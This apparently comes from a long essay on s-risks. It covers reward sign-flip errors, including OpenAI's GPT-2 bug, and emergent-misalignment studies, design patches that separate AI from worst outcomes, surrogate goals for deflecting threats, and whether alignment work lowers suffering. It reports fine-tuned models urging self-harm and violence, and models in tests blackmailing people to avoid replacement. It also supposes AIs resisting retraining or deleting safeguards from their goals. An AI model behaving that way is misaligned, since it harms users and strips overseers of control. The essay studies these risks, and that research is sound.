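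The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only after it had finished. They suggested letting any rater halt a run that was going wrong, much as Toyota's factory workers can stop the assembly line by pulling an Andon cord. OpenAI gave no figure for the cost and described no loss beyond the training run itself. The model could only write a sentence or two at a time.

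The company called the output "maximally bad", but it was the worst only according to a reward model trained on a few thousand choices between passages of fiction. Explicit fiction is far from the worst thing that could happen to anyone. The bug shows that a training process can reliably produce whatever its reward model scores lowest, but how bad that is depends on the range of outcomes the reward model covers.

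### Narrow training that makes a model malicious

The nearest equivalent in more recent models is "emergent misalignment", in which training a model to do one narrow thing badly makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 and published their results in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving the finished model extra training on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the model's answers when they then asked it about other things. The model told users to electrocute themselves, recommended violence to people who wanted money fast, and argued for wiping out humanity.

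Training on examples that don't involve code can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it at OpenAI with incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Models trained on correct advice about the same subjects did not become misaligned.

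One of their experiments comes close to a reversed reward. They trained o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, using either a grader that rewarded accurate answers or one that rewarded inaccurate answers. The second grader was meant only to make the model inaccurate, but the model also became more malicious in general as training went on. A version without safety training sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. The models also became less coherent, so the researchers chose versions from before this had gone too far.

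Wang and colleagues think that a model learns to imitate villains, among other characters, from its original training text, and that rewarding bad answers strengthens those villains. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced some of the internal features involved to web documents and found recurring stories about villainous characters and domination.

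How often models misbehave varies a great deal:

- In the original study, the worst of the models that anyone can download gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time, and a third of its answers were incoherent.
- In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, three new sets of harmful examples raised the misaligned share to 40%, with 99% of answers coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters.
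- In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), the rate was 26.8% after training on medical examples, 34.5% after financial ones and 27.3% after sports ones. The researchers used 168 prompts on other subjects and collected eight answers to each.

These rates are hard to compare because they come from different tests and judges. Domingues and colleagues therefore put eight models through the same tests after training each on 13 sets of examples. They measured the rise in bad behaviour as a share of the largest possible rise. The average was 0.565 for the worst model, Ministral-3-14B, though part of this may reflect lost ability. It was only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, perhaps because the training method changed less of that model's unusual architecture. They found no clear relationship between a model's size and the rise in bad behaviour.

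None of these models was pursuing the opposite of human values. An AI with a flipped sign would always seek the worst outcome, whereas most of these models still usually gave acceptable answers. Their faults also differed. Among pairs of models with the same score on the standard eight questions, 68% differed substantially in at least one kind of bad behaviour, most often deception.

The misbehaviour is also limited in ways that a true sign flip would not be. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) compared how the original model represented each test question with how it represented the training examples. The less similar they were, the less malicious the answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation of −0.73. Changing only the format of the examples, such as by rewriting medical advice as code, cut the effect by about half. Li and colleagues reject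 the explanation that the model switches to an evil persona. If they are right, emergent misalignment is more like a bad habit that spreads to similar situations than a reversal of the model's values.

The misalignment is also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's misaligned answers to 0.1% by retraining it on about 120 examples of secure code. But a powerful AI that wanted to minimise V would have strong reason to resist such retraining. The experiments measured only what chat models write in reply to questions, so they are weak evidence of what a system with long-term plans and real power would do. Still, they make it harder to assume that further training couldn't bring out malicious behaviour in a model trained to be helpful.

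### Would developers catch it?

Many people's first response to SignFlip is that somebody would notice. If the sign is wrong from the start of training, the AI will behave badly while it is still too weak to hide this or stop anyone from switching it off. In an online discussion of the GPT-2 bug, one participant said they had made the same mistake many times, and that the system had failed to learn. They estimated a less than one-in-a-million chance that an AI trained from scratch on the reverse of its intended objective would kill everyone before anybody noticed.

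This is a good answer to an error made at the start, but the sign could also flip later. A programmer might change the meaning of a setting without updating every program that reads it, and an AI that was still learning after its release could start to minimise its target. By then it might be able to conceal the change. Large training runs continue overnight because the computers are too expensive to leave idle. Even with careful engineers and automated tests, software companies still have serious failures when every check misses the same mistake.

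Better monitoring would help. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature, linked to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, that distinguished the misaligned models they examined from the aligned ones. It became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the models failed the usual tests. Asking the model may even help. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports that models' self-descriptions closely followed changes in their behaviour as training made them worse and then better again. But those researchers knew what they were looking for, and nothing suggests that the models were trying to hide it.

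### Would the system still work?

Most sign errors would break an AI without making it dangerous. Developers sometimes give an AI a bonus for trying new strategies, and reversing that bonus would discourage it from exploring and might stop it from learning much. If an AI improved itself by writing code, reversing its reward might make it write code that didn't run. SignFlip requires an accurate V and a highly capable AI in which everything works except one sign.

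However, developers fix or abandon obviously broken systems, so the errors that remain tend to be those that leave a system working. The GPT-2 bug also shows that two errors can occur together more often than they would if they were independent. If two sign errors each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in a training run, both would occur in one run in a million. If a single bug caused both, as at OpenAI, they would occur together whenever that bug did.

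### Is there a sign to flip?

Today's language models do not store a number V that an error could negate. Whatever values they have come from a huge amount of text and several kinds of later training, and are spread across billions of parameters. Experiments on emergent misalignment support this. Wang and colleagues identified ten internal features that strongly affected misalignment, and different features produced different kinds of bad behaviour. Li and colleagues looked for a misalignment direction shared by models trained on different examples. In one case, they took the direction found in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, which made the second model more misaligned.

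But reinforcement learning still uses a reward, and that reward can have the wrong sign. In the o3-mini experiment, a grader that rewarded wrong answers made a model misaligned well beyond the subject of its training. Vetter and colleagues made previously aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time by strengthening individual internal features, and brought misaligned models almost back to normal by adjusting features in the opposite direction. This is still far from a complete reversal of a model's values.

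Future systems may also work differently. If developers gave an already capable AI an explicit goal, a single sign error could again reverse it. Tomasik calls SignFlip a toy example that he hopes is unrealistic, and he worries more about realistic errors with a similar effect.

### One chance in a million

Even a very unlikely sign flip could matter, because there is so much room for suffering to increase. If an AI built to make paperclips has its goal flipped, few paperclips are lost, since most futures would contain few anyway. But if the future would otherwise contain only a tiny part of the physically possible suffering, an AI built to prevent suffering can prevent only that part, while a reversed one could create nearly all the rest.

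Tomasik supposes, for illustration, that the future would by default contain one millionth of the possible suffering. Let M be the greatest possible amount and p the probability of a sign flip. If an AI that cares about suffering would prevent all of it unless its sign flipped, then expected suffering is

Without concern for suffering: 0.000001 × M

With concern for suffering: p × M

Making the AI care about suffering therefore increases expected suffering if p is greater than one in a million. For example, let M be a million units, so the default future contains 1 unit. If p, the chance of a sign flip, is one in 100,000, an AI that cares about suffering prevents 1 unit but causes an expected 10.

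This result depends heavily on the assumptions. Let f be the share of M in the default future, g the share of that suffering that a caring AI would prevent, and s the share of M that a reversed AI would create. As long as f is much smaller than s, the break-even probability is approximately

p = g × f / s

| Default share of M (f) | Share prevented (g) | Share created by a reversed AI (s) | Break-even chance of a sign flip |
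|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 100% | 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 50% | 100% | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| 1 in a million | 100% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 11 in a million | 50% | 1% | About 1 in 1,800 |

The default share could easily be higher than in Tomasik's example. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a future with 1% of the possible suffering, for instance because of a cruel dictatorship or a war between AIs, would alone add ten in a million. A reversed AI might also cause much less suffering than the maximum, because people value many things besides the absence of suffering, and an AI that minimised all of them might spend much of its effort destroying knowledge or beauty.

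The calculation also compares an AI that cares about suffering with one that doesn't. Most people already want AI to avoid torture, so reversing ordinary human values would be terrible even without extra weight on suffering. Suppose a reversed AI with ordinary values would create 90% of M, and extra concern for suffering would raise this to 100%. With a one-in-100,000 chance of a sign flip, the extra concern adds an expected 1 unit of suffering instead of 10, which equals the 1 unit it prevents. The case against concern for beings that most people ignore, such as insects, is stronger, because a reversed AI might not otherwise create them.

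Nobody has a reliable estimate of p. The estimate of less than one in a million from the online discussion applies only if the sign is already wrong, so the overall chance by that route would be lower still. Another participant started at about one in 3,000 for a catastrophe of this kind, then lowered this to about one in 30,000 because of the arguments about early detection. Both figures are well above the break-even point in the first row of the table, but below the one in the last row. The GPT-2 bug isn't enough to estimate p reliably, because it is one known case among an unknown number of training runs, and the model was far too weak to hide anything.

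Tomasik calls his calculation simplistic and is unsure whether the risk of a sign flip makes concern for suffering harmful overall. He suspects that such concern does a lot of good, at least among people who can research these questions, and that wider public concern leads more people to do so. He is less sure about trying to write concern for suffering explicitly into an AI's goals. Doing so would be much safer if developers could make sign flips rarer. In the example with a million units, reducing the chance of a flip from one in 100,000 to one in 10 million would cut the expected harm from 10 units to 0.1, well below the 1 unit that the AI's concern would prevent.

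## Can alignment be designed so that its failures are not the worst ones?

Better engineering can make errors such as sign flips rarer, but it can't rule them out. A second approach is to choose a design in which an error would do less damage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest researchers in AI alignment, made this a principle of the field in *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017). He uses "hyperexistential risk" for any AI outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He wants an AI's design to be so far from any design with such an outcome that no simple mistake could turn one into the other.

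An AI that represents human values V exactly and maximises them violates the principle, because flipping one sign would make it minimise V instead. A blackmailer could also use V to work out which threat would be most effective.

Yudkowsky doesn't think designers can keep an AI the same distance from ordinary catastrophe, because any AI powerful enough to save the world could also destroy it if its internal limits failed. He compares this to a calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34, whose design is very close to that of one that gets −34. Engineers try to prevent the errors that would turn the first into the second. He thinks preventing such errors is plausibly the best anyone can do about ordinary catastrophes.

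Vast suffering is harder to cause by accident than extinction. A powerful AI with most simple goals would kill everyone as it rearranged the universe, but it would have to aim specifically at keeping people alive in agony. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that few goals lead to such outcomes and that designers can stay far from them. He also considers these outcomes so bad that even a tiny probability is worth reducing.

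He adds that they are narrow, "or at least it seems this way and we sure hope so". Suffering may arise as a by-product in a much wider range of cases. The indifferent AI that Sotala and Gloor describe would build miserable workers without identifying misery as an outcome, so keeping V out of its design would not help. The principle mainly protects against reversed goals and threats.

### A harmless worst outcome

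Yudkowsky first considers a simple patch in which the designers add a second term, W, so that the AI maximises U = V + W. W gives its lowest value to the existence of a piece of paper with a particular long string of characters on it, which would never turn up by chance. If a cosmic ray flipped the sign of U, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper. Everyone would probably die, but nobody would be tortured.

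The table uses invented numbers to show how this works. Each AI aims for the future with the highest number in its column, shown in bold.

| Future | V | W | Original goal (V + W) | Reversed goal (−V − W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People flourish | 100 | 0 | **100** | −100 |
| Universe full of agony | −100 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Universe full of marked paper | −10 | −1,000 | −1,010 | **1,010** |

Without W, the reversed AI would cause agony. W also has to fall with every extra sheet. If one sheet gave W its lowest possible value, a reversed AI could print that sheet and then use all its other resources to minimise V. The patch also fails if the error flips only the sign of V, or removes W first.

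Yudkowsky also rejects the patch because an AI able to rewrite itself would delete W. Only a sign error or a blackmailer would lead to a universe filled with marked paper, and only because W is part of the AI's goal. The AI could prevent this by leaving W out of its next version.

Suppose the chance of a sign flip is one in a million. If the AI keeps W, a flip leads to marked paper and lowers its score from 100 to −1,010, so the risk of a flip lowers its expected score by 0.00111. If it deletes W, a flip leads to agony but lowers its score only from 100 to −100, so the risk lowers its expected score by 0.0002. By the AI's own standards, the expected loss is more than five times as large with W as without it, so it has a reason to delete W even though this removes the protection its designers wanted.

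The second patch makes W about a kind of event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting W would no longer prevent these events, so the AI has a reason to keep it. The designers would have to weight W so that the AI put only a little effort into preventing the events, without neglecting V. If the AI would lose 1 unit of utility when nobody prevented the events, it would lose about 1 unit by deleting W and 0.00111 by keeping it. With these numbers, it would keep W as long as the chance of a sign flip was below about one in 910. But once it had removed every natural cause of the events, its original reason for deleting W would return.

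In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann doubts that the deletion problem is insurmountable. The AI could care about keeping its current goals, though he admits it isn't clear how to build this in without also blocking useful changes. The problem might not arise for an AI that chose its policy for every possible situation in advance, because it could act as if W mattered without rewriting its goals.

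Baumann also likes a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which the designers pick two excellent futures and score one at 1, the other at −1, and everything else at 0. Under certain assumptions, an AI that maximises this score creates the first future, and a reversed AI, which minimises it, creates the second. This would protect against a reversal, but not against a mistake in describing either future.

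### Leaving out what is worse than death

Yudkowsky prefers to keep complete human values out of early AI. He would build a "Task AGI", an AI with general abilities that carries out particular jobs for its operators and avoids affecting the world in ways they have not approved. It would not need a description of the worst possible effects to avoid them. A sign flip could still make it kill everyone, but it would not contain the information needed to identify a fate worse than death, even if the error also removed parts of its goal.

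This counts against telling an early AI to learn all human values, because anything that can identify the best outcomes can also identify the worst. The AI might still learn from labelled examples if people gave death and anything worse the same label. Bad outcomes short of death would get a different label, meaning that the AI should describe them to its operators. The values in the table are invented.

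| Outcome of a plan | Value to people | Label the AI learns |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is well | 100 | Acceptable |
| Some people are injured | −10 | Report to operators |
| Everyone dies | −1,000 | Avoid |
| Everyone suffers torture indefinitely | −1,000,000 | Avoid |

If an AI rated torture and death as equally bad, an error that made it seek bad outcomes would give it no reason to prefer torture, and killing people is usually easier than keeping them alive. In the GPT-2 bug, the reversed model wrote sexually explicit text because that scored lowest. If all unwanted text had received the same score, the model would have had no particular reason to choose explicit text. But equal scores would also have made the intended training cruder, since OpenAI wanted to discourage some texts more than others.

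An AI that cannot distinguish death from worse fates cannot protect people from those fates. If one plan had a 2% chance of killing everyone and another had a 1% chance of subjecting everyone to endless torture, it would choose the second. A commenter on Arbital's copy of *Separation from hyperexistential risk* points out that such an AI would also refuse to help a severely ill person who was begging to die.

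Another commenter doubts that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they fear. To learn that people value freedom from pain, for instance, it would have to compare that with being in pain. Yudkowsky expects a simple error might still lead such an AI to the real V. He claims only that using one label would move the design substantially further from the worst outcomes.

### Threats against an AI that cares

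A rival could also exploit an AI's values deliberately. Threats to create suffering work only on an opponent that cares about suffering, so they could work on an aligned AI but not on a paperclip maximiser. A rival could threaten to destroy the maximiser's paperclips instead, but destroying them would hurt nobody. Gloor points out that an aligned AI would never create such a dystopia itself, but its existence would give another AI a reason to threaten one.

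Current models sometimes make threats in tests. In the scenarios in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, models from every developer tested at least sometimes turned against the company they worked for. In some cases they blackmailed officials when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. These threats were against people in fictional companies, which is very different from extortion between superintelligent AIs.

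An obvious defence is to build an AI that never gives in to threats. Baumann thinks this might be valuable, but he warns that it gives rivals a reason to punish the AI for adopting the policy. They would target whatever the AI cared about most, which is what its designers were trying to protect.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a goal nobody would otherwise care about that designers add to an AI's other goals so that rivals will threaten it instead of people. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann introduced the name in 2017. Yudkowsky had a similar use in mind for W, because a blackmailer would threaten to print the marked paper instead of threatening to harm people.

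In Baumann's example, Alice is afraid that Bob will threaten to kill her. She changes her goals so that she cares even more about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing than about staying alive. Bob now threatens to make the sphere unless she pays him. Alice might still pay, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she survives.

Suppose a rival demands 10 units of resources from an AI and threatens to cause 100 units of suffering. The AI gives in 70% of the time, and when it refuses, the rival carries out the threat half the time. On average, the AI loses 0.7 × 10 = 7 units of resources per threat, and each threat causes 0.3 × 0.5 × 100 = 15 units of suffering. If a surrogate goal deflects every threat, the AI still loses 7 units of resources, but nobody suffers.

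A real surrogate goal might deflect only some threats, and it might encourage rivals to make more of them. Let d be the share it deflects, and n the number of threats for every one that rivals would have made without it. Then

Suffering = 15 × n × (1 − d)

If d is 90%, the surrogate goal reduces suffering unless threats become at least ten times as common. If d is 50%, it stops helping once they become twice as common. The AI also loses more resources as n grows, whatever the value of d.

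Much of the difficulty is making the surrogate about as attractive a target as the original. If it is less attractive, rivals will go on threatening people, and if it is much more attractive, extortion becomes more profitable. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, adds that each side knows things the other doesn't. For example, the AI's designers might think that either threat would take a rival 10 units of resources to carry out, when the rival has found a way to harm people with 8. They could deflect its threat by choosing a surrogate that requires only 7, but this would also make extortion easier for everyone else.

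Rivals also have to believe that the AI cares about the surrogate goal. They would normally judge this by its behaviour, but an AI that showed it cared by using resources to prevent platinum spheres would have less for everything else. Baumann hopes that developers could build AI systems whose goals can be inspected. He also suggests a goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat, although the AI would then have to tell threats from honest trade, which he says is quite difficult.

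A rival might also threaten both targets at once to increase the pressure. This is less likely if bigger spheres are worse, because the rival can then threaten to make a bigger sphere instead. Redirecting threats to a surrogate is harder still with many agents. If every member of Alice's family chose a different surrogate, a threat to kill her would frighten all of them, while a threat to make her sphere would frighten only her.

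### Recent theory and a first test

Surrogate goals belong to a wider class of agreements called safe Pareto improvements. These change how agents bargain so that nobody ends up worse off, however they would otherwise have bargained. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example based on Chicken, a game in which two players each dare or swerve. In their version, Player 2 can also concede, which gives Player 1 a payoff of 8 and Player 2 a payoff of 0. Player 2 would never do this alone, because swerving gives it a higher payoff whatever Player 1 does.

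Before playing, the two players can agree that each will write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and decide how they will act on each combination of answers. The table lists Player 1's payoff first.

| Choices | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, Player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, Player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
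| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

For instance, if Player 1 writes "dare" and Player 2 writes "swerve", Player 2 concedes in the real game and Player 1 hands over 3 of the 8 units. If both write "dare", they choose at random whether both dare or both swerve in the real game, which makes a crash less likely.

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The new game therefore has the same strategic structure, and the players should expect each other to make the same choices. Neither player does worse in any row, so they can accept the agreement even if each expects to win. In randomly generated games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments between players made such agreements substantially more common and more valuable. All of this assumes the players can make binding commitments. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments that others can check afterwards.

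The first experiments with language models are more modest. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to pay to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers wanted a model to give in to the second threat exactly as often as it had given in to the first.

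Simply explaining the idea and telling the model to adopt the goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning the model on suitable responses worked best, and a three-step method worked almost as well. The model first checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then translates it into the ordinary threat, and finally answers the translation in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention surrogate goals. If the first two steps are perfect, the model has to respond as it would to the ordinary threat.

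The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. Oesterheld and colleagues tested the models on 1,216 situations in which money might burn but nobody made a threat. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by about 1% to 5%, depending on the model, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. But GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

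The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. In early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues had to instruct them not to. The experiments also had no opponent that could choose which of the two threats to make. They show that a model can learn to treat both threats alike, but not that a rival would believe that it does so and threaten the harmless target.

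DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, warns that AI systems might not adopt such agreements even if everyone would benefit. An AI, or the people supervising it, could make commitments that rule the agreements out. For example, two AIs might each commit to demanding 60% of a disputed resource before either learned what the other had done.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes a February workshop on what AI companies could do about this, and initial tests of whether models are willing to make such commitments. Participants stressed the need to clarify the concepts and test models for unambiguously bad behaviour. The Center says its very limited capacity is holding up progress.

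### Correction, caution and the worst failures

Gloor agrees with Yudkowsky that people should not try to specify human values in full in early AI designs, which may be flawed. He suggests first building a low-impact AI to stabilize the world and prevent arms races, which would give people more time to decide what to do next. If an error reversed its limit on impact, the AI could be enormously destructive, but it would still have no particular reason to cause suffering.

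He also favours AI that accepts correction, because it would give people more time to notice and fix flaws. But a powerful AI might accept correction only because its goal rewards doing so, and a sign flip in that goal would then give it a reason to resist. Its designers would therefore need a way to switch it off that did not depend on its goal. Even then, an AI that reliably accepts correction would also accept it from cruel controllers.

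In another approach, the AI does what a human overseer would approve of after thinking about the situation for a very long time. Gloor expects this to prevent more bad decisions than relying on the overseer's immediate reactions. It would not help much if the overseer started with bad values, or if the AI wrongly predicted the overseer's judgement.

Gloor uses "worst-case AI safety" to mean prioritizing the alignment methods that look safest against particularly bad failures. He includes research on bargaining and decision theory, which might help AIs reach agreements that benefit everyone. He admits that many approaches are at too early a stage to tell which will help most.

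Some of this work could be useful even if alignment fails, because people might still influence what a misaligned AI is like. Developers who could not give an AI good values might at least be able to avoid giving it a goal that leaves it with little to lose. A paperclip maximiser, for example, considers an empty universe and a human utopia about equally bad, so it might take reckless risks in a negotiation.

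Such research can also backfire. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that many intuitive ways to reduce s-risks can have unintended consequences. It is studying when its own proposals might make matters worse, including how promoting safe Pareto improvements might undermine them.

### Language models already know what people fear

Yudkowsky's preferred AI would lack the information needed to identify the worst outcomes, but today's language models have it because they learn from human writing that includes accounts of torture, horror stories and religious descriptions of hell. Developers could try to remove such passages, but ordinary writing about medicine, crime or raising children also reveals a lot about what people fear. A model that knew nothing about these fears would be less useful and might cause harm without recognising it.

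Developers also teach models human values on purpose. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, one of the principles Anthropic has used for this is about whether an answer encourages violence. A model can't apply that principle without some idea of what violence is. Leaving out this later training may not keep developers from instilling values. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) challenges the assumption that a model's first training, on large amounts of text, leaves it relatively neutral.

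A weaker version of the principle might still work. Developers would try to keep the worst outcomes out of the AI's goals while accepting that it will know about them. A model can know what people fear without having a goal that refers to it, much as a doctor can know which drugs are deadly without wanting to poison anyone. Developers could, for example, train a model with a grader that gives every forbidden answer the same lowest score, but not with one that ranks these answers by how cruel they are.

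It is hard to tell how much protection this would give. The experiments on emergent misalignment suggest that training can turn knowledge into behaviour fairly easily, even though none of the insecure code used to train GPT-4o included a ranking of outcomes by suffering. If the model drew on villains from its original training text, as Wang and colleagues think, then a developer could follow the single-label rule perfectly and still bring out a cruel character.

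The Center on Long-Term Risk now concentrates its experimental work on this problem. It considers malicious personas an especially worrying kind of alignment failure for s-risks. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* emphasizes spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness, because an AI with these traits might create suffering deliberately. Warncke, Riché and Tan (2025) argue in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that preventing malicious personas probably reduces existential risk too.

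The Center on Long-Term Risk has helped develop a technique called inoculation prompting. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, so that the model associates the behaviour with that instruction and is less likely to show it when the instruction is absent. The Center reports that this can prevent emergent misalignment, and that Anthropic found it effective against the kind that results when a model learns to cheat its reward. A 2026 publication from the Center discusses a factor that confounds results with this technique, so the size of the benefit is still uncertain.

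The Center has also studied whether models can become spiteful without seeing any malicious examples. It trained models on games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, so that hurting an opponent is as good as helping oneself, and tested whether they became spiteful in other situations. It had not published the results as of its 2025 review. If the models did become spiteful, developers would have to watch for spite even in training that has nothing to do with human values.

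## Does alignment work raise or lower expected suffering on balance?

The answer depends on how often alignment work leads to near misses and on how bad they are. Suppose the work moves some probability away from futures with an unaligned AI. A share f of it goes to near misses, and the rest, 1 − f, goes to futures with an aligned AI. Let u, n and a be the average suffering under an unaligned AI, a near miss and an aligned AI. Each unit of probability moved then changes expected suffering by

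f × n + (1 − f) × a − u

If an aligned AI causes the least suffering and a near miss the most, so that a < u < n, the work lowers expected suffering as long as

f < (u − a) / (n − a)

The fraction is the suffering avoided by having an aligned AI instead of an unaligned one, divided by the extra suffering when alignment narrowly fails instead of succeeding.

In an invented example, a = 1 and u = 10. If a near miss causes 1,000 units of suffering, the limit on f is 9/999, or about 0.9%, so the work would have to produce more than 110 aligned AIs for every near miss. If a near miss causes only 20 units, the limit is 9/19, or about 47%, and the work would have to produce only slightly more aligned AIs than near misses.

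The result changes if a is greater than u. DiGiovanni once guessed, very tentatively, that humans would cause slightly more suffering in space than an unaligned AI would. If that is right and an aligned AI simply helped humans do what they wanted, even perfect alignment would raise expected suffering. If near misses were also worse than an unaligned AI, the work could not reduce expected suffering at any value of f. Gloor expects a to be lower than u because a compassionate AI would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid creating miserable workers. Tomasik suggests that near misses could also cause less suffering than an unaligned AI. If both a and n are below u, the work lowers expected suffering whatever f is.

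### The worst near misses

Since n is an average, a few extreme cases could account for most of it. Gloor expects most failed attempts at alignment to cause about as much suffering as a typical unaligned AI, but worries about the exceptions. Suppose that ordinary near misses cause 10 units, the same as an unaligned AI, and that f is 30%. Alignment work then lowers expected suffering if n is below 31. The table shows how rare the worst near misses must be to keep n below 31. All the figures are invented.

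| Suffering in one of the worst near misses | Largest share of near misses that can be this bad |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 1 in 47 |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 476 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 48,000 |

Whether alignment work raises or lowers expected suffering therefore depends on the cases people know least about. Nobody has seen a near miss by a powerful AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2 bug is no basis for estimating whether one in 500 such failures would be catastrophic or one in 50,000.

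The model also assumes that the alternative to alignment work is an unaligned AI. Byrnes disputes this in his comparison with darts, because he expects every developer to get at least close to human goals. To allow for this, suppose that the work moves a probability x out of the unaligned futures, as before, and also turns a probability y of near misses into successes. Expected suffering then falls if

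y / x > f − (u − a) / (n − a)

With n = 1,000 and f = 30%, the right-hand side is about 29%. If research moves ten percentage points of probability out of the unaligned futures, it creates three points of new near misses and must turn about 2.9 points of other near misses into successes to offset them. When near misses are this bad, anything more than a very small net increase in their probability raises expected suffering. If Byrnes is right, x is close to zero, and alignment work lowers expected suffering whenever an aligned AI causes less suffering than a near miss.

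### Published verdicts

Gloor at first thought that, on downside-focused views, alignment work was roughly neutral or slightly positive if researchers paid little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they took great care to avoid them. He expected a lot of overlap between aligning AI and avoiding the worst failures, since AI that accepts correction, more time to think, and a better grasp of the foundations would help with both. He also expected many researchers to choose methods with several layers of protection, which is sensible for any unfamiliar and complex problem. But he thought the overlap might shrink if researchers came under pressure because they believed advanced AI was close.

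In a later essay for alignment researchers, he was less definite. He wrote that alignment work arguably makes some s-risks more likely and others less likely, and that it is hard to tell which effect is larger at the margin. AI companies would still try to align their systems if altruistic researchers stopped, so it is unclear what to compare their work with.

Gloor also considers the question less important than it seems. Because the sign is so uncertain, he expects the net effect of alignment work to be smaller than that of measures aimed directly at s-risks. This doesn't quite follow, since an effect can be large even if nobody knows its sign. In the example with n = 1,000, each unit of probability moved lowers expected suffering by 9 units if f is zero, but raises it by about 41 if f is 5%. His advice to combine alignment work with targeted measures, so that the whole package reduces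 s-risks, doesn't depend on this point.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's doubt that alignment work is robustly positive for reducing s-risks is close to Gloor's later position.

Byrnes expects alignment research to reduce s-risks on balance, though he doesn't claim to have a watertight argument. St. Jules was not convinced either way. Another participant in their discussion, who works on AI safety, warned that people who have made a career of it are probably biased towards thinking it does good. That is a reason to give favourable verdicts somewhat less weight, but it doesn't settle whether alignment research reduces s-risks.

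### When nobody can tell the sign

St. Jules described his position as "complex cluelessness". A person is in this position about an action if they have substantial reasons to think its total effects are good, substantial reasons to think they are bad, and no good way to weigh them. This differs from a coin toss, where a person has no information and it seems natural to treat the two sides as equally likely.

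St. Jules suggested testing a model with every reasonable set of assumptions. If the sign of the result stays the same, disagreement about the assumptions doesn't matter. If it changes, he thinks it is inappropriate to pick one set and act on its result. In the model above, the sign changes easily. He said that learning about sign flips and similar dangers had made him more clueless about basically every intervention, and that he was looking for ways to combine projects so that one could offset the risks of another.

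Byrnes thought this was too pessimistic. He imagined two equally skilled teams with an hour to prepare for a complicated new board game. One studies the rulebook and plans, while the other throws the rulebook away and watches television. The first team has no feedback yet, and some of its ideas may backfire, but Byrnes would still bet on it. He likewise thinks a lot of safety research is much better than not thinking about the problem in advance.

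The comparison works best when the planners are aiming for the result we judge them by. Both teams want to win the same game, whereas most alignment researchers are trying to make AI do what people want, and the question here is whether this reduces suffering. They could plan very well for their own goal and still do badly at reducing suffering. The comparison is much stronger for research on the worst failures themselves. Byrnes gave the example of studying what would happen if a cosmic ray changed one bit in an AI's memory, which he considered clearly better than nothing.

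Byrnes's other answer was that some safety publications are good on some plausible views and harmless on all the others, so nobody has to weigh their benefits against their harms. Where a publication does carry a risk, researchers can look for a change that removes the risk and keeps the benefit. St. Jules agreed that research kept private is mostly harmless, apart from the time it takes, but thought the effects of publishing it were harder to judge. For example, if researchers who don't much care about s-risks publish ideas about them, they might draw attention away from their own priorities, or they might increase cooperation. The two eventually agreed that they differed mainly over how much technical work is harmless on every view, with Byrnes thinking most of it is and St. Jules thinking very little is.

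They also disagreed about how much a vague danger should count. Byrnes compared a researcher to a firefighter, who uses water even though a wet wall might have unforeseen effects. He would drop a project with a clear and specific benefit only if it had a comparably clear and specific drawback. St. Jules replied that the drawbacks he had in mind were as specific as the benefits. He seems right, at least about near misses, because the mechanism by which alignment work could do harm is about as well described as the one by which it could help.

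### Can intuition settle it?

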